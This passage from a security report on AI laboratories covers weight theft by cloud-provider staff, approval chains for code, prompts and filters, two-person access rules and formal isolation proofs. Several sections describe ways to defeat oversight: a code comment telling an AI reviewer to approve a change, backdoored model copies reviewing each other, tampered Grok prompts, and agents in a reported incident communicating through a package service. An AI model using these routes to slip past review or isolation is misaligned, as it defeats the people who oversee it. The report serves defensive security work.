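A research design from 2024, Ascend-CC, already leaves the processor out of the trusted computing base. Turning such a design into a product takes years, and Thiergart and colleagues say that laboratories have to approach vendors while the vendors are still planning their chips. Others in the field also consider the work important. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts to rank areas of AI security by importance. Confidential computing came fourth and a tamper-proof module for weights came eighth. (Gekker works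 for Irregular, which sells security services to AI companies.)

### The dispute over data-centre staff

In late 2025 a critic argued publicly that Anthropic was breaking its own security policy. Anthropic had adopted the stricter ASL-3 standard that May, promising strong protection against several kinds of attacker, including corporate espionage teams. But its models run in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it. The critic argued that if an executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, a competent team could extract the weights without much difficulty, because it would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines holding them and could alter the access logs.

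The critic put the chance of an attempt in the following year at about 6% across all three companies, and didn't call Anthropic's choice reckless. The critic objected that the written policy promised protection against such a team when Anthropic probably couldn't provide it.

Anthropic's deputy head of information security replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every environment, including the cloud, but that he couldn't discuss particular partners. Another Anthropic employee argued that the scenario was out of scope because the standard excluded "sophisticated insiders", who, he or she said, could include people working for a partner company. The critic and several others had taken "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff.

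The policy's wording made the disagreement worse. It defined the excluded group by their access to "systems that process model weights", which could describe many people in a data centre. The Anthropic employee later said he had taken this to mean people with authorized access to the weights themselves. He counted partner staff with only physical access to the machines among the attackers the standard covered. His impression was that Anthropic was well protected against them, although he didn't know all the details of how it had checked its partners' controls.

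That explanation narrowed the dispute to whether someone with physical access can get the weights out. A defender of the cloud companies pointed to AWS's Nitro System, which gives AWS staff no way to log in to customers' machines. NCC Group, a security consultancy, reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine that claim. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite the same review but acknowledge that outsiders often find such restrictions hard to verify. The critic answered that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success, and that Anthropic's own paper on confidential inference describes protections most data centres don't yet have.

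The memory attacks support the critic's general point, since they used cheap equipment to defeat hardware that is supposed to exclude the operator. But they don't show that anyone could steal Anthropic's weights, because none of them targeted Nitro or read a GPU's memory, and outsiders don't know what other controls Anthropic's partners use.

How well a TEE protects weights also depends on whether the adversary is one employee or the whole company. A technician acting alone has to get past guards, cameras and colleagues, and a TEE prevents the technician from simply logging in and copying memory. If the company is the adversary, it controls the guards, cameras and records. *C8s*, a Kubernetes design that treats operators as untrusted but relies on whoever installs the machines, is meant to protect against a lone employee and accepts the risk of an attack by the company.

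Many laboratories could reasonably make the same choice, because a cloud company caught stealing a customer's model would face criminal charges and lose other customers. Laboratories that do so should state the choice in their policies and include the provider's staff on their privilege maps. A laboratory that won't accept the risk needs its own building, or at least its own guards and inspectors in the provider's building.

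## Requiring approval for changes and for access

Attestation moves trust from the person who runs a machine to the person who edits the list of approved software. Firewall rules, permission lists and the model registry have the same weakness, because anyone who can edit them can remove the protection they provide. A laboratory therefore has to control changes as well as access, usually by requiring a second person to approve each change.

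### One change, from proposal to production

An engineer at the example laboratory wants the serving software to group customers' requests more efficiently. The engineer edits a copy of the code, signs the edit with a personal key and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the edit into the main code. A member of the team that owns the code reads and approves the change. The approval covers only that version, so it lapses if the engineer adds a line afterwards.

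The engineer could still compile the program on a laptop and add code that nobody reviewed. To prevent this, the laboratory runs all builds on a separate service. The service starts a clean machine, fetches the approved code, compiles it and signs a provenance record. The record lists the program's hash, the version of the code it came from and the service that built it. Engineers can't log in to the build machines or use the signing key.

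Before a serving machine starts the program, a deployment check compares the program's hash with the record, verifies the signature and confirms that someone other than the author approved the code. It blocks any program that fails. The new version then handles 1% of customers' requests for a few hours, then 10%, then all of them. The laboratory keeps the previous version ready in case it needs to roll back.

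The deployment check makes the earlier steps compulsory. Without it, anyone with access to the serving machines could copy an unreviewed program onto them.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), grades the security of the build step. Level 1 requires a provenance record. At level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs the record. At level 3, the service must also prevent one build from influencing another and keep the signing key away from the build's instructions. The build levels don't cover review, but a newer part of the standard grades the handling of source code, and its highest level requires two people to agree to each change. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that its build pipeline verifies signatures using SLSA, but didn't give a level.

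Borg, the system that starts and manages programs in Google's data centres, has a deployment check called Binary Authorization for Borg. Before a job starts, the check compares it with a policy for that service, which can require that the code was reviewed and built on a trusted system. Google aims to stop an employee acting alone from running code that could reach users' data. A team can first run the check in a mode that only records violations, to find out which of its jobs would fail before the check starts blocking them.

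### A pipeline that signed malicious releases

In December 2024 an attacker took over the release pipeline of Ultralytics, which makes popular image-recognition software. According to an analysis by PyPI, the main public store of Python packages, the attacker opened a pull request from a branch with shell commands hidden in its name. An automated job ran those commands with the project's privileges, which let the attacker plant code in a cache that the release job later used. The release job then published two versions of the software containing a cryptocurrency miner.

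The malicious code was never in the project's source, so reviewers could not have seen it. The two releases carried valid signed records of their origin because the project's real pipeline had built them. The records still helped investigators work out what had happened. A few days later, the attacker published two more versions with a stolen token that the project had not revoked. Those versions had no signed record, so users who required one would have rejected them.

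In terms of the privilege map, an outsider could write to something the release job executed. SLSA level 3 forbids this kind of cache poisoning. A laboratory that checks only for a valid signature would have accepted the first two releases, so its policy should also state which build services it trusts and at what level.

### What needs the chain in an ML system

Most companies already review code. Several other inputs to an ML system can change its behaviour just as much, but engineers often keep them outside the code pipeline to adjust them quickly.

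| What changes | Who should consent | What the system checks before use | What one person could otherwise do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | A member of the team that owns it | Provenance record and approval | Run any program with the service's privileges |
| Training data and settings | A second researcher and the data's owner | Hashes of the data files and the settings file | Train a hidden behaviour into the next model |
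| Weights | The release approver | Signature on the model files | Swap one model for another |
| System prompt | Someone responsible for the model's conduct | Hash of the full text the model receives | Change the answers every customer gets |
| Safety-filter thresholds | The safety team | Match with the approved value | Turn the filter off |
| Grants of access | The owner of the asset | Match between permissions and approved requests | Give themselves everything else in this table |

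Changing a single character can disable a filter. For example, if one scores each request between 0 and 1 and blocks anything above .5, deleting the decimal point raises the threshold to 5, and the filter blocks nothing. A reviewer could easily mistake this for a tidying edit. The deployment check can help by rejecting thresholds outside an agreed range.

OpenSSF released version 1.0 of a tool for signing model weights in April 2025. A large model consists of many files, so the tool hashes each one, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. Changing even one number in a file changes its hash, which then no longer matches the manifest. The signer can use a stored key or log in through Sigstore, a free service that issues a short-lived certificate for the signer's identity and records the signature in a public log. Hashing 2 TB at 2 GB a second takes about 17 minutes, and several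 processor cores can share the work.

A signature on a model gives weaker assurance than a signature on a program build. Other people can check a program if its build is reproducible, but nobody will repeat a training run that cost tens of millions of dollars, and two runs on many accelerators rarely produce identical weights. The laboratory therefore has to trust the training cluster's record of how the weights were produced. Approval of training data gives even weaker assurance. No one can read trillions of tokens, so the approver is approving only the source and the sampling method.

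### xAI's system prompts

In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, twice found that someone had changed the instructions of its chatbot Grok without approval. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that after one of these changes, Grok briefly ignored sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin said in February that an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". Users could read Grok's prompt, and xAI removed the new instruction after some of them spotted it. Babuschkin argued that the system was working as it should, because publishing the prompts had exposed the problem.

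On 14 May, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone changed the prompt of the version of Grok that replies to posts on X. Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about unrelated subjects. In a statement that VentureBeat reprinted, xAI said the change broke its policies and that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented". Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that the company reversed it. xAI did not say who had made the change or how. (Grok itself blamed "some rogue employee", but a chatbot's account of its own maker's staff is not evidence.)

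According to xAI, someone bypassed its review process in May. Users were again the first to notice the change. The live service most likely accepted a prompt without checking for an approval, though the person may instead have misused a legitimate override.

xAI promised further checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without review, a monitoring team on duty day and night, and publication of the prompts on GitHub. Publication lets outsiders criticize a prompt, but it doesn't prove that the running service uses the published text. A deployment check that compares the two would.

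A third incident, in July, had a different cause. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that an update to code elsewhere in the system had reactivated discarded instructions. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the bot. Reviewing the prompt file wouldn't have caught the fault, because it was in the code that assembled the final prompt. This is why the table includes a hash of everything the model receives. It is also a reason to release the code, prompt, thresholds and weights as one numbered bundle, so that a rollback restores all of them together.

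Staged release would have reduced the damage. If the July update had reached only 1% of replies, 16 hours of exposure would have produced about as many bad answers as ten minutes at full release. Staging works for faults that people notice, but a hidden behaviour triggered by a rare phrase would probably pass through every stage.

### Two people for access to weights

In 2025, Anthropic automated a rule requiring a second person's approval for access to its model weights. An employee who needs access logs in with a physical security key, writes a justification and gets the second person's authorization at the time of the request. The access expires automatically. One stolen account is no longer enough to reach the weights, and the security team has less activity to watch because fewer people have access at any moment.

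The two-party rule is mainly a defence against a thief who has taken over the account of someone who uses the system. The ASL-3 standard did not cover theft by the users themselves, because it excluded "sophisticated insiders", a group that included anyone who could request temporary access of this kind. Anthropic also listed "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls as something it still had to reduce.

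The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues goes further, requiring dual authorization for critical operations on protected models and on the keys that guard them. At least one of the two people must hold the highest internal clearance. The system itself must enforce the rule, either by splitting a key between people or through an approval workflow. The NIST text that the draft builds on also suggests rotating the duty, since two people who always approve each other's requests have more chance to collude.

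The scope of an approval matters as much as the number of approvers. If the approval opens a general login, the requester can do anything during the session, including copy the weights. The draft partly addresses this by allowing only tested and signed code to run in a weight enclave. Two people who approve access there are approving the use of known programs, and a new program must be signed first. The people who sign code then become the obvious target, so they need a second approver too.

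Most access to weights comes from programs. The example laboratory's 40 training runs each save a checkpoint every hour, which makes 960 writes a day, too many for anyone to usefully approve one by one. The second person has to give consent earlier, when someone changes the job's code or gives the job an identity.

### When both approvers fail together

The appeal of a second approver comes from multiplication. If an attacker has a 1% chance of compromising each approver, and the two chances are independent, the chance of compromising both is:

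0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%

Now add a 0.2% chance of some event that compromises both at once. The attacker succeeds if that event happens or if both approvers fail separately:

0.002 + (0.998 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.0021, or 0.21%

That is about 21 times the first answer. (The result is nearly the same, 0.206%, if each person's 1% already includes the 0.2%.) The shared event accounts for about 95% of the risk, though it is only a fifth as likely as the compromise of a given approver.

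A third approver barely reduces the risk. If all three were independent, it would fall to 0.0001%, but the shared event keeps it at 0.2%. Halving the chance of the shared event lowers the risk with two approvers to about 0.11%. A laboratory with two approvers should therefore usually make them more independent before adding a third.

Two approvals can easily fail from a shared cause. If both approvers log in through one identity system, its administrator can approve requests as either of them. Their laptops may run the same flawed software, they may share a manager who wants the release out today, or they may habitually approve whatever the other sends. An intruder on the approval server can also record consent that nobody gave.

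The SL5 draft addresses the same problem in equipment by requiring encryptors from different suppliers, and the NIST guidance it cites warns that such diversity also adds complexity, which can lead to mistakes. The equivalent for people is an approver from another team, with a different manager and a separately administered security key, but that person will also know less about the work.

### Emergency access

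Sometimes nobody else is awake to approve a request. In its text on dual authorization, NIST tells organizations to consider what happens when public safety requires an immediate response. Most systems with approval rules have a bypass, which engineers call break-glass access. Google's deployment check, for example, has one and records its use for later audit.

The example laboratory could keep a separate emergency identity for the engineer on duty. It would work for an hour and give access only to the live service, and using it would immediately alert several people. The next working day, somebody who wasn't involved would compare the logs with the engineer's written reason, undo any temporary change still in place and ask why the normal approval process was too slow.

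Without that review, people routinely use the bypass because it is quicker. Attackers can also cause an outage to get emergency powers, or to hide their use of those powers among genuine uses. Counting uses of the bypass each month is an easy safeguard, since a sudden rise means that either the approval process or the service has a problem.

A laboratory can design its approval rules so that many emergencies don't require bypassing them. A rollback restores a version that two people already approved, so one engineer can be allowed to do it alone, provided that the laboratory has removed versions with known security flaws from the list of permitted rollbacks. One person can also safely be allowed to switch a service off or revoke a credential, because the worst result is an interruption to the service. That is serious for a hospital, but for most other users it is only expensive. Reading weights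 or loosening a filter should require two people even at night. If the laboratory can't find a second approver at 3 a.m., it can pay one in another time zone, which is better than creating an emergency route to the weights.

### Whether approval is worth the delay

The best-known evidence against approval rules comes from DORA, a research programme, now at Google, that surveys software teams. *Accelerate* (2018), by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, reported that teams which needed approval from an outside manager or board released less often, took longer to deliver changes and recovered from failures more slowly, while their changes failed just as often as other teams'. DORA's 2019 report found that organizations with heavy external approval were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers.

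These surveys rely on self-reported data, and organizations with fragile systems may create approval boards in response to failures. The finding is still plausible, because a board that meets weekly sees a summary of a change and can't tell whether a particular line of code is wrong.

But DORA did not measure sabotage, which is half the reason for separating duties. A rule against acting alone would show no benefit in the failure rate of a team that had no dishonest members, and a team might go years without one. DORA's findings and the case for separating duties conflict less than they seem to. Forsgren and colleagues recommend review by a colleague, backed by automated tests, and argue that this also satisfies rules on separation of duties. A colleague who reads the code within the hour is quicker than a board and better placed to notice something odd. xAI needed one such colleague and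 a service that would not run without that person's consent.

There is still disagreement about how independent the reviewer should be from the author of a change. A colleague on the same team understands the change but shares the author's deadlines and assumptions. An outsider is harder to corrupt along with the author but may approve the change without understanding it. Understanding probably matters more for most code, but changes that could release weights or disable a safeguard are few enough that a laboratory can require approval from both.

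### Review capacity when AI writes the code

All of this assumes that the reviewer has time to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 at a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The company took until the tenth month to reach its target, by which time it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

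| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | Early-2025 level | 3.1 times as many |
| People reviewing | Early-2025 level | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests that drew a written comment fell, but the total grew so much that their number still rose by about two thirds. The number that no human reviewed grew roughly ninefold. Reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without comment, both before and after. These silent approvals are awkward for security because the system records that two people consented, even though the second may not have read any of the change.

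The share of changes that engineers later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that such measures miss hidden defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. These measures would also miss sabotage, since a skilled saboteur would submit changes that work. The company was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on spending, so its figures may be more extreme than most.

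In a sample of popular open-source projects, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review on 61% of pull requests written by AI agents, although a maintainer can read a change without leaving a record. Agents also wrote 72% of the review comments. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human code. A study by He and colleagues found no extra rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge.

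Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, and that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls lines of code an imperfect measure and says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but more lines still mean more work for reviewers. The company expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up.

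A laboratory can keep the review workload manageable by requiring careful human review for only the most sensitive changes. As a rough estimate, if 40 engineers each propose five changes a day and a proper review takes 20 minutes, each engineer spends an hour and 40 minutes a day on reviews. If AI triples the number of changes, that becomes five hours, and people will start approving changes without reading them. Limiting careful human review to the most sensitive tenth reduces the five hours to half an hour. The other nine tenths get automated checks and run with few privileges.

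The privilege map can help choose that tenth, which should include anything that touches the weight store, the registry, permissions, prompts, filters or the release pipeline. It must also include changes to the list of what counts as sensitive, because otherwise an attacker will start by removing items from that list. Anthropic followed this logic in 2025 for the code repositories that hold weights and security infrastructure, requiring extra reviews of some changes, signed edits and a named team for each critical area.

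Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, think that approval means little if the person giving it doesn't understand the work. They propose that independent auditors question the people responsible for a sample of important research, who must explain it without help from AI. If they can't, work on that piece stops until they can, and repeated failures suspend the team's right to release. Auditing only a sample limits the effort required. As far as Bodkin and colleagues know, no laboratory has published such a commitment. The idea is untested, but it would at least detect a team whose approvals had become automatic.

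### What an AI reviewer adds

Companies have mostly responded to the shortage of reviewers by using more AI. In 2025 Anthropic used Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. By June 2026 an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change before it could merge. Anthropic tested the tool retrospectively and found it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its public chat service.

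That result is useful because the company's existing checks had missed every one of those bugs. Anthropic doesn't say how many false alarms the tool would have raised over the same period. It also attributes the faulty code to its engineers, so the figure is weak evidence of how well Claude catches its own mistakes.

The value of a second reviewer depends on whether it misses the same flaws as the first. For illustration, a human reviewer might catch half of 100 flawed changes and an AI reviewer a third. If they miss flaws independently, about 33 flawed changes get past both. If the AI catches only flaws that the human also catches, 50 get through and the AI adds nothing. If the AI replaces the human, about 67 get through.

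When one copy of a model writes code and another copy reviews it, the reviewer will probably share any misunderstanding the author has of a library or security rule, because both have the same training. The reviewer can still catch slips, as a writer does on a second reading, and it helps to show it only the code and not the author's explanation.

Two copies of the same model could share nearly all of their failures when the harm is deliberate. In the earlier calculation, a shared cause with a probability of 0.2% raised the risk from 0.01% to 0.21%. If there is a 1% chance that someone has trained a hidden behaviour into a model, and two copies of it act as author and reviewer, the chance that both are compromised is close to 1%. The second approval then adds almost no protection. A model from another company would be more independent, though its maker may have trained it on much of the same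 public text and code.

An attacker can also submit code designed to compromise AI-based code review, which Thiergart and colleagues list among the threats that the SL5 draft has to cover. A crude example is a code comment containing an instruction to approve the change. The reviewing model cannot reliably rank that comment below its own instructions.

AI review hasn't clearly solved the problem of volume either. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers and found that those who used AI review reported no less difficulty keeping up, and some worried about relying on it too much. The paper also quotes the software company StrongDM, which takes the opposite position and instructs its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

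A laboratory can get the benefit of AI review and avoid most of the risk by limiting the reviewer's privileges. An AI reviewer that can read, comment on and block a change, but can't approve it, opens no new path to production. An attacker who takes it over can at worst delay changes and let flaws go unnoticed. A person still has to read the code for the most sensitive changes.

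## What a formal proof of isolation covers

A formal proof shows mathematically that a program meets a written specification for every possible input, and a computer checks each step. This can establish more than a reviewer's approval, which means that the reviewer looked for flaws and found none. Researchers have proved isolation properties of several operating-system kernels and hypervisors, and AWS now runs one of these in its cloud. An assessor relying on such a proof needs to know exactly which property it establishes and which parts of the machine it leaves out.

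### Noninterference

A formal proof of isolation usually establishes noninterference, a property that Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982. Suppose a machine runs two domains, High and Low, and High holds a secret that Low must not learn. Noninterference means that Low observes the same thing whether or not High acts.

Let α be any sequence of actions by the two domains, and let purge(α) be the same sequence without High's actions. Let run(α) be the state of the machine after α, and obs(s) the part of state s that Low can see. Then for every α:

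obs(run(α)) = obs(run(purge(α)))

A toy machine has two counters, h and l, which both start at 0. High's action H adds 1 to h, action L adds 1 to l, and Low sees only l. After the sequence L H L, h is 1 and l is 2. Without High's action, the sequence is L L, which leaves h at 0 and l at 2, so Low sees 2 in both cases.

Nobody can try every sequence, because there are infinitely many. The proof needs only two facts about single steps, that H never changes l and that what L does to l depends only on l. Low's view starts the same in both runs, so it stays the same however long they are. Proofs about real systems use a similar argument. *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (2015) describes a check on models of two hypervisors, which showed that the memory starts separated and that every permitted command keeps it separated.

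We now add a single-slot cache, which holds the data of whichever domain acted last. Low's step takes 10 nanoseconds if the slot still holds Low's data and 100 if High has replaced it.

| Sequence | Value of l | Duration of Low's second step |
|---|---|---|
| L L | 2 | 10 ns |
| L H L | 2 | 100 ns |

The theorem still holds, since l is 2 in both rows and the proof doesn't model a cache. But if Low has a clock, it can now tell whether High acted. A program in High can send a secret by acting for a 1 and staying idle for a 0. If each bit takes a microsecond, the channel carries 1 Mbit/s, which is enough to steal a key.

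An engineer can include the cache in the model and count the duration of each step among the things Low observes. The equation then fails for the sequence L H L, and no proof is possible until someone changes the machine. For example, the machine could empty the slot before each of Low's steps, so that they all take 100 ns.

Many proofs use a version of the property that compares two states instead of two runs. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* explains it with two machines that each have a public and a private register. If the public registers match before a step, they must match after it, whatever the private registers hold. A program breaks this rule if it sets the public register to 1 only when the private register holds a certain value.

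Useful systems also have to let some information through. Slides by NICTA (2013), an Australian research institute, show a computer with separate partitions for the internet, a malware filter, office work and an audit log. Internet mail must be able to reach the work partition, but only through the filter. Intransitive noninterference is a variant that allows information to flow only along listed routes.

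### The seL4 proof

seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that provides little more than memory protection, scheduling and message passing, and leaves drivers and file systems to ordinary programs. Its proof links several descriptions of the kernel:

1. An abstract specification describes what each system call should do. One set of theorems shows that this specification enforces the security properties.
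2. A more detailed, executable specification sits between the abstract one and the C code. Refinement proofs show that anything a lower level can do, the level above it allows.
3. For some Arm and RISC-V processors, automatic tools check that the compiled binary matches the C code. Users of those versions don't have to trust the compiler.

The integrity theorem shows that a program can't change data without authorization. *seL4 enforces integrity* gives an example in which a small trusted component manages access to several networks, while a large copy of Linux acts as the router and only ever gets access to one back-end network. The theorem helps to confine the router, so the engineers have to verify the small component but not Linux.

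Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013) proved the confidentiality theorem, a form of intransitive noninterference. It was harder to prove, partly because refinement doesn't automatically preserve secrecy. If a specification allows a call to return either 0 or 1, a program that returns a bit of someone else's key complies. Murray and colleagues had to modify seL4 before the theorem held. In *seL4*, a page of notes on their paper, Reid calls this the first really convincing proof of its kind after more than 30 years of attempts.

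The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C, and its original proof had about 200,000 lines, or about 23 per line of code. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) puts the original effort at about 20 person-years. That is about 435 lines of verified C per person-year.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions under which the theorems apply. The table gives the main ones.

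| Assumption | What someone has to check separately |
|---|---|
| The assembly code is correct | About 340 lines on Arm |
| The kernel starts in the right state | About 1,200 lines of boot code |
| Cache and address-translation management have no effect on the kernel's behaviour | Low-level code and the processor's manual |
| The hardware works as the model predicts | The processor's design and physical condition |
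| No device misuses direct access to memory | Every such device and its driver |
| The model includes every channel that carries information | Timing, which the project knows the model omits |

The seL4 project also acknowledges a weakness in its treatment of virtual memory. The proof relies on a list of conditions about how the kernel accesses memory, and nothing ensures that the list is complete.

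The second-last row is a problem for ML because a GPU reads and writes main memory directly. According to the NICTA slides, the confidentiality theorem also applies to single-core systems. The 2013 proof by Murray and colleagues therefore does not cover a training server with dozens of cores and eight GPUs, even if the server runs seL4.

### Proofs about cloud systems

seL4's designers could keep their kernel small, but cloud companies already had large hypervisors. SeKVM, from Columbia University, showed a way round this in 2021. The researchers divided KVM, the Linux hypervisor, into a core of a few thousand lines that controls memory protection and a much larger remainder that they treated as hostile. They then proved that the core alone protects the confidentiality and integrity of each virtual machine's data, on processors with several cores. Eurasia Review's *The First Hacker-Resistant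 Cloud Software System*, a university press text, describes SeKVM as KVM "with some small changes". The proof applies to that modified version for Arm processors. A cloud company that runs standard KVM gets no assurance from it.

Arm used similar methods on its Confidential Compute Architecture, which creates protected areas called realms. The hardware keeps realms apart, but firmware decides which memory belongs to which realm. In 2022, researchers from Columbia and Arm proved the security and correctness of an early version of that firmware, including code that runs on several cores at once. In a 2023 paper, Arm staff combined theorem proving on the specification with automatic checks on a prototype. They ran these checks during development so they could find errors before the design was final. Both studies covered prototypes, and a company that ships modified firmware would have to repeat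 the work.

The Nitro Isolation Engine is the most important case for a laboratory that rents machines. AWS rewrote the part of its hypervisor that separates virtual machines as a small Rust program, and took privileges away from the rest of the hypervisor. The rest still controls when virtual machines are created or moved, but it must call the engine for any operation that involves a customer's data. OpenSSH's monitor works the same way.

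Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, announced a proof of about 260,000 lines in December 2025. It has since grown to 330,000. AWS designed the program for verification from its first line and left out features of Rust that are hard to reason about. The specification covers even small cases. For example, if a virtual processor asks to turn itself on, the engine must return the error "AlreadyOn" and change nothing else. The proof also shows that the engine clears a customer's memory before anyone else can use it. (That kind of clearing was missing from the GPUs affected by LeftoverLocals.)

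The confidentiality theorem allows certain declassified information to leave a virtual machine, as any practical version must. AWS used separate tools to verify the locks that coordinate the engine's work on several cores.

The proof doesn't yet cover the whole engine. In a 2026 conference talk, Chong, Dockins and colleagues said it covered the core operations for managing virtual machines, power management, some utility calls and part of the error handling. Control of PCI devices and virtual interrupts is still to come. GPUs connect as PCI devices, so an ML company would most want the proof to cover PCI device control. The engine runs only on AWS's Graviton5 processors, starting with general-purpose machines rather than GPU servers.

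Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* lists the Rust compiler and the hardware among the proof's assumptions. Where seL4's binary proof applies, it still relies on assumptions about the hardware but not about a compiler. AWS has released its general proof tools and plans to let third parties inspect the engine's code and proofs. Until that happens, customers must rely mostly on AWS's account of what the theorems state.

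Firecracker, the microVM monitor, has been only partly verified. AWS uses Kani, a tool that checks every possible execution of a piece of Rust code within set bounds, on Firecracker's rate limiter and part of its virtual-device code. AWS reported in 2023 that Kani had found a rounding error that let a guest exceed its bandwidth limit by up to 0.01%. The excess was too small to matter, but ordinary tests had missed the error. These checks don't establish that one microVM can't affect another.

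| System | What the proof or check establishes | Where it applies | Scale or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | Correctness, integrity and confidentiality | Supported configurations, with confidentiality for one core | About 20 person-years for the original proof |
| SeKVM | Confidentiality and integrity of virtual machines' data | A modified KVM for Arm | A verified core of a few thousand lines |
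| Arm realm firmware | Security and correctness | Prototypes | Specialists working alongside the developers |
| Nitro Isolation Engine | Correctness, integrity and confidentiality | Core operations on Graviton5 | 330,000 lines of models and proofs |
| Firecracker | Absence of certain errors, within bounds | Rate limiter and some device code | Minutes of computing for each check |

### Proofs about access policies

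Access policies are much easier to verify than kernels because they are short and have no loops. Zelkova, a tool that AWS described in 2018, translates a policy into a logical formula and passes it to an automatic solver. To compare policy A with policy B, it asks whether any request q satisfies:

allowed_A(q) ∧ ¬allowed_B(q)

If the solver finds a request that A permits and B forbids, it shows the engineer that request. If it proves that none exists, A is no more permissive than B. The example laboratory could write B to allow only requests from its own accounts. The same proof would then show that no outsider can read the weight store, which thousands of test requests could not establish.

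Cedar, a policy language that AWS released in 2023, comes with proofs about the language itself. Its developers modeled the authorization rules in Lean, a language for writing programs and machine-checked proofs, and proved, for example, that Cedar refuses any request that no policy permits. Customers run a separate Rust version that the proofs don't directly cover, so the developers send large numbers of random requests to both versions and compare the answers. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) reports that the proofs uncovered four bugs and the testing uncovered 21.

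Neither tool can determine what a policy was meant to allow. The laboratory's first registry policy let the training account mark its own models as approved. A proof that outsiders have no access would have succeeded, because the training account isn't an outsider. To find the mistake, an engineer has to check specifically whether that account can change the approval field.

Policy proofs also usually cover only what each account may do directly. The engineer can use a solver to fill in the access matrix accurately, but still has to do the reach calculation to find indirect paths, such as the researcher's route to the live service. A solver also couldn't have found Microsoft's link that was valid until 2051, because Azure kept no record of such tokens.

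### What attackers can still use

Meltdown and Spectre, which researchers disclosed in January 2018, exploited processor behaviour that the models in kernel proofs left out. To save time, a processor starts on instructions before it is clear whether they should run, and discards the results if they shouldn't. On many Intel processors, Meltdown let an ordinary program make the processor fetch data from the kernel's memory before the permission check took effect. The processor discarded the data, but traces remained in the cache, and the program could recover the data by timing its own memory accesses. With Spectre, an attacker trains the processor to mispredict which way a victim's code will branch, so that the victim's code leaves the traces.

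Neither attack made a theorem false, since the theorems described a processor that never does this. A related attack, Foreshadow, extracted secrets from Intel's SGX enclaves through the cache, as the security company Distrust notes. (Attacks with probes on the memory bus defeat the same assumption physically.)

Timing channels remain even on a processor without such flaws, as the toy machine shows. In 2019 Qian Ge, Yuval Yarom, Tom Chothia and Gernot Heiser proposed that operating systems should provide "time protection" as well as memory protection. Their version of seL4 gives each domain its own part of the shared caches. When a core switches domains, the kernel clears the state the previous domain left in that core and pads the switch to a fixed length. Some leaks survived on the Intel and Arm processors they tested, because the hardware had no way to clear all of that state. Researchers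 have since added a clearing instruction to an open processor design, and others have begun to formalize what a proof of time protection would need, but laboratories can't yet buy a server with such a proof.

AWS reduces the problem by assigning whole processor cores to each virtual machine, so customers never share the two levels of cache inside a core. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* says the company also guards against classes of leak for which nobody has shown a practical attack. But cores on one chip can still share a larger cache and the path to memory, and both may carry signals.

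Device firmware is another gap. A GPU has its own processors, firmware and page tables, and the *GPUBreach* attack showed how corrupting those page tables can lead to control of the host. NVIDIA writes some of its security firmware in SPARK, a language whose tools can prove that code is free of certain errors. Such proofs are valuable, but they cover much less than a proof that two customers' jobs on a GPU can't affect each other. There seems to be no published proof of isolation for a complete GPU server.

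Even when the proof is correct, a system's configuration can weaken isolation without any attack. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Verified information flow security*, the seL4 theorem takes the current access policy as input and shows that the kernel allows no flows beyond those the policy implies. If an engineer gives two partitions a shared block of memory, they can communicate through it without violating the theorem. OpenAI's July 2026 incident is a larger example. The agents communicated through a package service they were allowed to use, so proven isolation between their virtual machines would not have prevented it.

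A specification can also be wrong. The seL4 project says that formal proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, by Pedro Fonseca and colleagues (2017), examined three systems that spread data over several machines and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the code that connected the verified part to the operating system and network, three were in specifications and two were in verification tools. None were found in the protocols that the proofs covered. An assessor should therefore start with the code that connects the verified part to the rest of the system, and then read the specification.

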